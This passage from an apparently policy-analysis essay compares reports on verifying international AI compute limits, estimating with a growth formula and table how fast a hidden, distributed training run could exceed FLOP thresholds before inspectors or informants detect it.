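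Harack and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that developers will be able to train large models across many data centers with hardly any loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly, reducing the compute needed. They conclude that governments would have to check small data centers as well as large ones. They think nobody could verify such rules today, but that five years of serious effort would probably be enough to develop and install the necessary equipment.

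The reports disagree mainly about what inspectors would have to look for, and less about what inspectors could do. If Harack and colleagues are right about scattered training, inspectors who only look for thousands of chips under one owner will miss dangerous runs by groups of smaller owners. The evidence so far supports their view only in part. The losses from scattering training are modest across a few well-equipped sites, but nobody has shown that they stay small across thousands of sites.

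Neither report has a technical solution for home computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification, each of which could work without the others. Three use equipment in or near AI chips, and the other three are informants, interviews and intelligence services. The report acknowledges that a network of thousands of consumer devices would undermine the equipment-based layers. It says the other three should remain useful because such a network would have many accomplices, but this argument has the same weaknesses as the reporting formula.

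### Detection before dangerous growth

Inspectors don't have to find every small project, as long as they can detect and stop any that grows before it reaches a dangerous size. The IAEA applies a similar principle to plutonium.

To apply this to a training run, governments need to know how quickly the run could grow and how long they take to react. Suppose a group can do c FLOP a year when it starts and its computing power grows steadily by a factor of g a year. After t years it has done a total of

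c × (g^t − 1) ÷ ln(g).

Take a group that starts with 16 unregistered H100s, which do about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a year. Suppose the group adds chips fast enough to grow fivefold a year, about as fast as the record for pooled runs has grown, and stays hidden by spreading them out. If it takes governments a year to find and stop the run, the group has done

2 × 10^23 × (5 − 1) ÷ 1.61 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP,

half of the draft's limit of 10^24. If it takes them 18 months, the total is about 1.3 × 10^24, and they are too late. The group passes the limit after about 16 months.

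| Yearly growth | Time until 10^24 FLOP | Time until 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 50 years |
| 5x | 16 months | 2.7 years |
| 20x | 11 months | 20 months |

The table ignores the efficiency lost by spreading the chips out, which would give inspectors more time. But better algorithms would shorten the 16 months to between 10 and 11 if they cut the compute needed for a dangerous model to a third each year.

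Informants alone would probably be too slow. At least two-thirds of the informants in Beri and Baker's sample came forward within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but some had to try several times before anything happened. Ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years, longer than a group growing fivefold a year would need to reach either limit. The real delay may be longer, because Beri and Baker studied only cases in which informants succeeded. A yearly check of chip records would fit within the 16 months if governments needed no more than four months to act on the findings.

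Decentralized networks may not grow steadily. A marketplace such as Gensyn, which claims the equivalent of more than 5,000 H100s, could switch many of its chips from harmless work to a forbidden training run within days. Governments should therefore measure how much computing power a network could bring together, even if its current runs are small.

The standard also fails for people who modify a published model, because a group can fine-tune a model as strong as Kimi K3 without growing. If a few days on 16 chips are enough to make such a model dangerous, a yearly check will almost certainly miss the fine-tuning. Governments would have to prevent it before the weights are published, while there is still one company they can inspect.
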